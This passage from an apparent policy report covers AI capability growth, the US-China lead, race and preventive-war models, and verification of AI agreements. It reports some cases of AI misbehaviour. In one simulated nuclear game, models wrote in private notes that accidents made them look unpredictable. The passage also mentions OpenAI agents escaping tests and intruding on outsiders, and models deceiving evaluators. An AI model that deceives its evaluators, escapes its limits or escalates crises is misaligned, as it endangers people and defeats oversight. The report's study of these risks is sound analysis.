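A cheaper and more dangerous policy is launch on warning, in which a country fires when its sensors indicate incoming missiles, before any warhead has landed. Leaders who trust their submarines to survive can wait to see whether the alarm is real, but those who expect to lose all their nuclear weapons have less than 30 minutes to decide. Pimpale says missiles fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could arrive in about ten minutes. In 1983 Soviet satellites indicated five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated it as a false alarm.

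An example with invented figures illustrates how much the policy matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a serious false alarm reaches a country's leaders, and that they would launch after 1 in 100 such alarms if they trusted their hidden weapons, but after 1 in 10 if they didn't. Losing that trust would raise the chance of a nuclear war by mistake over 30 years from about 0.6% to about 6%, even though AI had not made a first strike possible.

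Other precautions carry similar risks. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and junior officers with authority to launch could use it wrongly. Keeping a person in charge helps less when that person has ten minutes to decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* also warns that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias.

Sarah Kreps, in the same Perry World House collection as Fearon, argues that much of the danger comes from the long period in which nobody knows what AI can do, so faster development could make the world more stable. It would do so if it showed early on that submarines were still safe, but if they turned out to be vulnerable, a rival would have had less time to adapt, which is the case that worries Winter-Levy and Lalwani most. They want governments to avoid describing AI as a wonder weapon and to check their nuclear systems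 for flaws that AI could exploit.

Governments could also agree to limit interceptors, surveillance satellites or the compute used for weapons research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign, since only the other side would gain. But the leading country would be the target of a rival's mistaken launch, so it has a reason to make that rival confident enough to wait.

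## How fast AI capability grows and what a lead is worth

The speed at which a rival's AI improves determines how long a country has to adapt to it, by hiding its missiles better or repairing its software. It also determines how much a lead of a few months is worth and how long Amodei's slowdown could last.

### Doubling times

Something grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, as money does at a fixed rate of compound interest. If C₀ is the starting value and d is the doubling time in months, the value after t months is

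C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d)

A value that doubles every six months is four times as large after a year, while one that doubles every four months is eight times as large, so a small error in the doubling time changes the result a good deal.

Pruet and colleagues estimate that training compute has increased ten-billionfold since 2010. That is about 33 doublings in 16 years, or an average of roughly one every six months. But Qian describes a shift of compute to post-training, which makes the size of the largest pretraining run a poorer guide to ability than it used to be.

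The best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, published by the non-profit METR. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025.

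To get these numbers, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the human time, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so the common reading of the horizon as the time an AI can work alone is wrong. An agent's chance of success also isn't 50% on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

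The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that also applies to the newest figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more than errors in the human times do. When METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. The November figure is close to the slower of these two rates.

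### What the tasks leave out

METR's main tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Developers have improved their models fastest on this kind of work because they can train them by reinforcement learning, automatically rewarding each correct answer. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

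METR has begun to test judgment as well. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether an intrusion is an attack, or how a rival will respond to a strike, is probably more like these tasks than like debugging.

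The word "exponential" has a more basic problem. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI ability has no natural unit like the degree for temperature, so how fast it grows depends on what people choose to measure. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score, about five extra points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. The same models can therefore show steady gains on the index and exponential gains in time horizon.

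Using data from inside the companies, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's equivalent figure for Mythos Preview was about four hours. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they may take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows it. Naam thinks the remaining gap is large and growing.

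OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to those percentages gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The task length for 80% success rises only from 13 minutes to 16, which supports Naam. The estimate is crude, with only two data points for each month, but it suggests that on real work, the length of task AI can complete half the time is growing at about half the yearly rate found in METR's tests, and the length it can complete 80% of the time is growing much more slowly.

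### How far behind is China?

Trump says the United States leads "by a lot". Epoch AI's index, the longest-running measurement, has had an American model at the frontier since 2023. The table compares it with a US government test (The Decoder, *China is falling behind in the AI race*), a British test (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*), an estimate by the software non-profit Mozilla (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*), and a comparison of hacking ability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

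| Estimate by | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
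| Mozilla | September 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI (Barry) | November 2026 | Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

All of these figures are under a year except Epoch's maximum. They measure slightly different things, because some compare countries and others compare open-weight models with closed ones, though the best open-weight models are Chinese. Not all the testers are neutral, since the American centre is a government body and Mozilla promotes open models.

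The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI depends on the unit used to measure it. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. On Epoch's index, where leading models scored about 150 in late 2025, 3% would be nearly five points, or almost a doubling of the time horizon. The gap is much larger on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In late November its best American model scored 65 and its best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, though the firm had recently changed its tests in ways that pushed Chinese models down.

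Developers also release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. An analyst can compare it with the nearest American model above or below, which makes the gap look too long or too short, or fit smooth lines to both countries' models. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the smooth lines. They are better for averages, but extending them can give badly wrong forecasts. In Mozilla's fit, the horizons of open-weight models doubled every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5, which would have closed the gap in about eleven months. By late November, Tom's Hardware expected the gap to grow to as much as nine months because of the new limits on rented chips and distillation.

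Comparing public models also understates the American lead if American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do. Four to nine months is a reasonable range for the lead in public models, but the gap between what the two governments could use in an emergency may be longer.

### What six months amounts to

At METR's rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, since 2^(12/3.6) is 10.1. A rival six months behind has 2^(−6/3.6) of the leader's horizon, or about a third. If both keep the same pace, that ratio never changes, but the difference in hours keeps growing:

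| | Leader | Rival six months behind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 8.5 hours | 18.5 hours |
| In 6 months | 86 hours | 27 hours | 59 hours |
| In 12 months | 272 hours | 86 hours | 186 hours |

Whether the ratio or the difference matters depends on how the AI is used. Suppose breaking into a certain kind of power grid without human help requires a horizon of 80 hours. The leader gets there in a little under six months, and the rival gets there six months later. However fast both are improving, the leader has each new ability to itself for six months. That is long enough to repair software or raid a network, but much too short to build a fleet of interceptors.

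A shorter doubling time gives the leader a larger advantage during those months. If horizons doubled every five months, as OpenAI's own research tasks suggest, a rival six months behind would have 44% of the leader's horizon. If AI progress sped up so much that horizons doubled every 1.8 months, the rival would have 10%.

### Spending the lead on a slowdown

Suppose the leader is L months of normal progress ahead, then slows to a fraction r of its former pace while the rival carries on as before. The rival gains 1 − r months of progress every month, so it catches up after

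L / (1 − r) months.

A leader that slows down and uses up its whole lead gains extra time for safety work exactly equal to that lead, whatever speed it chooses. If it is eight months ahead and moves at half speed, the rival takes 8 / 0.5 = 16 months to catch up. The leader makes eight months' progress in that time, so it gains eight months. At three-quarters speed, the rival takes 32 months to catch up and the leader makes 24 months' progress, so the gain is again eight months. That is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants, and a leader that kept three months of its lead would gain only five.

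The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of L. At half speed, a four-month lead lasts eight months and a nine-month lead lasts 18. Nobody in Washington could tell Qian how large a lead would be enough, and people there would also have to agree on how large the lead is now.

The formula also assumes that the rival's pace doesn't change. If the rival moves at a fraction s of its old pace, it catches up after L / (s − r) months. Chinese developers might slow to 80% of their old pace if they had weaker American models to copy. An eight-month lead would then last about 27 months with the leader at half speed, and the leader would gain 13 months instead of eight. But if AI made Chinese research a quarter faster, the lead would last 11 months and the gain would be about five. The lead could also end almost immediately if the rival stole the leader's model weights.

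A slowdown would cost less if a lead in models were worth little to begin with.

### The case that adoption matters more

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that spreading a new general technology through the economy adds much more to a country's power than inventing it first. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) tests this on three industrial revolutions. Around 1900 Germany was ahead in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy largely by adopting machine tools across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It didn't, because American businesses made wider use of computers.

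Ding has applied the same idea to China. In a 2023 article he argued that it has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at getting ordinary firms to use it, so foreigners overrate its power, as they once overrated the Soviet Union's. This contradicts a common argument in Washington, that China is better than America at putting AI to use and that America must keep its one advantage, the best models. Qian also doubts that argument, and thinks people who make it often mistake Chinese plans for achievements.

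Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, extended the argument to war in *Engines of Power* (2023) by studying how electricity affected armed forces. It changed communications, lighting and manufacturing as well as weapons, but only after a long spread through civilian industry. Countries with strong electrical industries gained the most. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar course, so the side with more engineers and factories used to working with AI would benefit more than the side with the best laboratory.

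The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to change how they work. The last step is slow because it depends on training, trust, law and organisation. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as they are in most military work. Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

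In the same terms as the pacing sum, a country's lead in deployed AI is its lead in models plus the extra time its rival takes to adopt them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States is seven months ahead in models and needs 36 months to put a new one to use across its forces, while China needs 24. China would then be five months ahead in deployed AI. If the adoption times were reversed, the American lead would be 19 months. In both cases the 12-month difference in adoption matters more than the seven-month difference in models, and export controls on chips would not speed up a country's own procurement.

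The evidence from recent wars mostly supports this view. Russia soon had guided drones like Ukraine's without being a leader in AI, and the strike on the Minab school went wrong because of an old database entry. The market also offers some support. According to Mozilla's count in Tom's Hardware, seven of the ten models that developers used most in August on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, were Chinese. Low prices explain much of this. In the American government's tests, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model in five of seven cases, and The Decoder suggests that a good enough model at a low price may win over the best one. But the biggest Chinese models need a lot of hardware. Mozilla recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Moonshot's Kimi K3, so a country short of chips will struggle to spread its own best models.

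If Ding is right, a race for the best model is a poor reason to risk a war or an accident, and a slowdown of several months would do the United States little harm. Beijing would also have less to fear from American laboratories than its officials suggest.

### When AI improves AI

This history may be a poor guide in a few areas where a better model is useful almost at once. A hacking team can switch to a new model in a day. AI developers can adopt one even more easily, because they write the software, use it themselves and need nobody's permission. The result could be recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process that advocates of sabotage deterrence fear. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each new model would do more of the work of building the next, which would then arrive sooner.

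METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for signs that AI was speeding up the company's progress, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main results. As of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, which implies that without AI the pace would have risen by only about a fifth. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those estimates little weight, since a person who writes code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

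Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complains that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate needs far more and better evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending explains much of the acceleration, Naam reports, whereas METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

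The result at Anthropic is probably real, since OpenAI's figures support it, but it doesn't mean America's lead will grow. Chinese developers also say their models speed up their research. If Chinese AI at a given level helps Chinese researchers as much as American AI at that level helped American researchers, China will follow the same path some months later. The lead would then stay the same length, but each month of it would be worth more as growth sped up.

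The lead would get longer only if American developers got more out of AI than Chinese developers with equally good models. They probably can, because they have more chips. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, and the heaviest use was ten times that. A Chinese laboratory that has to ration its chips can't match that, even with the same model. This advantage in computing power is the best argument for chip controls and Beijing's best reason to fear them.

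### Evidence that would decide it

The disagreement is about whether, and how soon, a lead in AI models produces a lead in fielded military strength. If Ding is right, an army with good data, trained staff and last year's models should do about as well as one with the newest models. If the people who expect fast acceleration are right, the side with better models should pull ahead in observable results, such as successful intrusions, drone hit rates or the time it takes to design a weapon, within a year or so of taking the lead in the laboratory.

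Cyber operations will probably provide the first evidence, because states can field a better model there so quickly. If a new model enabled a run of serious breaches in the months before Chinese developers matched it, that would show that even a short lead has military value. If defenders with older models mostly held out, that would support Ding's argument. Targeting and drones would take longer to judge, since both sides would have to use AI in the same war or in realistic exercises, and few outsiders know how well Chinese units use the AI they have.

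Hunting for submarines and building missile shields would come last. At current rates, the rival would match the model that designed such a system long before anyone finished building it. A seven-month lead could be decisive here only if AI first made factories, sea trials and procurement many times faster, and neither METR nor OpenAI measures how much AI speeds these up.

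## Whether rivalry makes war or an AI accident more likely

Even a lead in AI with little military value can do harm if people take risks to win or keep it. Developers who fear losing may skimp on safety, and a government that expects to fall behind for good may attack while it still can. Theorists have a simple model of each danger, and researchers have tested parts of both by putting people and language models into simulated races and crises.

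### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

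A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bessent's statement that nothing would matter if China won implies an enmity close to 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win brings a gain of se. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

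s = µ / (en)

or at total safety if that comes to more than 1. More enmity lowers safety, and so does every extra team. A larger µ raises it, because cutting corners gains little when skill decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone's capability is public. For two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

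| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Teams take the most care when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, because they have to choose one level of safety for every situation. A team that knows a rival is close behind can cut its safety sharply. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's AI has only a 20% chance of being safe. If the leader took more care, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

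When enmity is lower, full information is safer than private information, because a team that can see it is well ahead has room to be careful. The United States and China are close to having full information about each other's progress, since published tests put their models within months of each other. But inspections that revealed who was ahead could make bitter rivals more reckless, unless the inspectors also enforced limits.

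### Assumptions behind the race model

The percentages aren't forecasts, and some of the assumptions behind them fit AI poorly. In the model, the winner takes everything. If AI brings only ordinary advantages, a team that finishes a few months late loses little, so it has less reason to gamble. The model also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, but a company whose agents escape from a test loses time and customers, so some safety work makes up for the time it takes.

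*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that giving every team a payoff of zero after a disaster assumes that the disaster hurts everyone equally. In the model of *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback themselves, and that risk grows the more often they cut corners. The intrusions by OpenAI's agents fall between these cases because they harmed outsiders but not the whole world.

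If a government is sure its rival will press on, holding back doesn't spare it a shared disaster, so the size of the disaster hardly affects its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches this result formally, with players who deploy early however large the catastrophe is. The result doesn't hold if one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. *Against racing to AGI* argues for such a link, in which racing by one side makes the other race too.

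There is some evidence that competition already erodes safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites the safety researchers who resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. They were describing competition between companies, so their complaint is little evidence of what rivalry between states adds. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. In the model, the chance of disaster is 99% with 72 equal teams, full enmity and no information. But most of those projects could never have competed at the frontier, because few teams can afford the chips.

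### Fighting before the balance shifts

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general version of the second danger. Suppose a strong state expects to become weaker, and in each of two periods there is a prize worth 1, such as control of a trade route. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability p, and the winner keeps the prize in both periods, so fighting is worth 2p to it.

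If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. In the second period the declining state would win a war with probability only p′. The rising state makes the offer then, and it has no reason to offer more than p′, because that is all the other could get by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p′, and fighting now pays if

2p − p′ > 1

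If p = 0.7 and the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.5, the left side is 0.9 and peace is possible. If its chance will fall to 0.2, the left side is 1.2, and no offer the rising state can make today is enough. The rising state could promise a generous share later, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong. This war can happen even if neither state is mistaken or malicious.

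Peace is possible in the first case only if the rising state hands over at least 90% of today's prize, and few leaders could defend that concession at home.

The damage done by war makes preventive war less attractive. If fighting destroys a share d of the prize, war is worthwhile only if (2p − p′)(1 − d) is more than 1. If power falls from p = 0.7 to p′ = 0.2, a war that destroys more than a sixth of the prize is not worth fighting. If war destroys more than half, no fall in power can make it worthwhile, which is one explanation for why nuclear weapons discourage preventive war.

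This protection weakens as the future gets longer. With ten later periods instead of one, even a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 makes fighting worth 7.7, before subtracting any damage, and peace worth at most 6. Someone who expects AI to give a rival permanent dominance is in effect adding periods to the model.

Powell finds the same mechanism in first-strike advantages, because a state that chooses to talk gives the other a chance to hit first. Suppose a state would win 65% of the time if it attacked first and 35% if the other did. Under Powell's condition, patient states would then go to war if fighting destroyed less than about 23% of the prize. A cyberattack that blinded an enemy's forces could create such an advantage.

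Powell concedes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that a shift in power has to be very large to cause war, larger than everything the two sides would save by not fighting. States that see a shift coming can also spend more on arms to offset it. China's spending on its own chips is one such offset, and it makes a sudden collapse in Chinese power less likely.

### What an agreement would have to change

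An agreement could prevent this kind of war by making the fall smaller. In the example, peace is possible as long as p′ stays at 0.4 or above. A slowdown by the leading country would help, and so would chip sales to the country falling behind.

It could also let the rising state commit to giving more later. If the declining state were sure of 0.5 in the second period, however weak it had become, peace would be worth up to 1.5 to it and fighting only 1.4. Powell suggests that third parties can help make such a commitment possible. In AI, the rising state would have to give something it could not easily take back. Chips already installed in Chinese data centres would qualify, but rented computing time would not, because the supplier can cut it off.

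Finally, the two states could protect each other's ability to retaliate, which would keep war highly destructive for both however the rest of the balance shifts. Hotlines change neither the balance of power nor how destructive a war would be. They prevent wars that start from a mistake, but a shift in the balance can lead to war without one. Better information can even make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

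### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces now use language models in planning, so researchers have tested what these models recommend in a crisis. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. The players advised the American president during a fictional confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. They first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China had either escalated or tried to preserve the status quo.

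GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models resembled the experts less. After a de-escalatory first move, human teams acted aggressively in the second move about 65% of the time, while the models did so 73% to 86% of the time. Describing every member of a simulated team as a pacifist, or as an "aggressive sociopath", did not significantly change the models' choices.

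The human experts' choices changed with China's behaviour, but not significantly with what the researchers told them about the weapon's accuracy or its crew's training. After an AI accident, then, a rival's conduct may matter more than the quality of the machine. However, this was one scripted scenario, and the players mostly took an American view.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment, now mainly of historical interest, in which eight invented countries, all run by the same model, chose from 27 actions over 14 turns. The researchers ran the game ten times for each combination of five models and three opening situations. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the game began without a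 conflict. Every model built up its countries' armed forces, although disarmament was an option.

Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in that peaceful opening, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes 7% of the time. But Rivera and colleagues wrote conflicting goals into the countries' descriptions, which made some rivalry likely from the start.

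In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the stated intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

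Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. This is the logic of preventive war, in which a player who faces certain defeat later gambles now. But Payne's evidence for that logic is weaker than it looks, because in some scenarios the player was told that the opportunity might not come again.

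The game also included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level and once because Gemini chose it. Some models wrote in their private notes that an accident could be useful because it made them look unpredictable. A government might see the same advantage, which would undermine an incident channel that relied on honest admissions.

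Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though the models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

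Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made some 32 choices between them. At a 2% chance of a nuclear strike per choice, nearly half of such games would include one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the difference between answering one question and trying to win a long contest. A model loses nothing when its simulated country is destroyed, and neither study had people play the same games for comparison.

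Jensen and colleagues' finding about consistency matters more for staff officers. When they asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an adviser who asks once could get either answer. The models also chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That may reflect real differences in doctrine, but an American planner who used such a model to predict an enemy's decisions could overestimate the risk of attack.

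### People playing at the race

Fewer experiments have tested how people behave in an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous players ran competing companies and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Games lasted at least five rounds and ten on average, and the player who had made the most progress by the end won technological supremacy. Falling behind drove players to choose unsafe development.

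This result fits badly with part of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team far behind stops trying to overtake because the risk isn't worth it. If governments behave like the players, a country pushed further behind by chip controls might take more risks. But the players were strangers pretending to run companies, whereas a government has generals, scientists and allies who can object.

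Larger exercises use more realistic players but weaker methods. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants act as the US National Security Council during an AI crisis. Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play by policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. In a session about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, finding out who was responsible emerged as a key need, according to *Infinite Potential*.

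TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That was a judgment built into the game, not a result of it. Such games can show which information officials ask for, but they cannot measure how likely a war is. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that the effect of AGI on competition between the two countries has received comparatively little rigorous study.

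### Why a lead might keep the peace

These models give some support to people who want America to stay ahead. In the race model with public information, a leader ahead by at least e takes every precaution, and its rival gains nothing by cutting corners. This is close to Amodei's reason for wanting a lead. In the two-period war model, a state whose chance of winning is already half or less never gains by attacking. If China already expected to lose a war with the United States, a wider gap might not provoke it to attack.

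A lead in AI affects the risks of war and of an accident differently. A wide lead lets the leader be careful, but a lead that is still growing gives the other side a reason to act soon, and over many periods even a weaker state can gain by fighting early. The safest gap would be wide, steady and visible to both sides. Moolenaar's sliding limit on chip sales aims to keep the gap steady, while the general policy of getting as far ahead as possible does not.

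Past rivalries are mildly reassuring about the risk of war. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but the government didn't start one, partly because the Red Army could have overrun Western Europe. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test and decided against it. The race to the Moon did not lead to war. The naval race between Britain and Germany was followed by war, though historians disagree about how much it contributed.

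Governments have been readier to use force against weaker countries' nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States has attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both can. But the peaceful cases are few, and Payne notes that people can study only nuclear crises that ended without nuclear use, which may make restraint look more reliable than it is.

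The record on accidents is worse. In 1967, while both superpowers were racing to reach the Moon, a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Three months later, Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. Engineers had warned that the spacecraft was not ready to fly.

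## Whether rivals could check each other's promises

An agreement could slow a race or soften a shift in power only if each government could tell whether the other was keeping it. Some promises are easier to check than others. Inspectors can count chips, but it is much harder to find out why somebody used them, or whether an officer really made a decision that software had proposed.

### Promises that leave a trace

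Arms control works best on large objects with a single purpose. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and does one thing, so a satellite can count it. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI resembles both. A data centre that trains frontier models is a large industrial site, but the same chips can power a chatbot or a forbidden training run, and the finished model is a file that its owner can copy and hide.

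Promises to limit compute or restrict where chips may be located are the easiest to check, because they concern hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN scientific advisers, names compute as one of the most promising things to verify.

A promise to test models before release is harder to check. Governments could confirm that a developer had run an agreed test, but the test might not show what the model would do later. The UN brief says current methods for studying a model's inner workings aren't good enough for developers to prove much about their models to anyone else. Chinese official guidance already lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk, according to The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules don't give independent evaluators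 an ongoing presence inside laboratories. A rule about release also wouldn't cover models that a company or an army uses only internally.

Checking a ban on certain uses requires judging intent. American rules forbid Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips from using them for military purposes, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business, which could expose a front company but not a genuine business that also works for the army. In 2015 Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping their companies. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former diplomat Jay Kimmel calls the pledge unenforceable because neither country trusts the other to judge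 intent.

A promise to keep weapons under human control is the hardest to check. A Ukrainian attack drone looks the same whether its pilot or its software flies the last stretch, and a technician could change the software after inspectors leave. An army could also show inspectors the officer who approves strikes without showing whether that officer ever refuses one. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say rules on AI weapons can be verified to a "very limited" degree today and a "limited" degree after five years of serious effort. They think governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after the same five years of effort.

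### Hiding a training run

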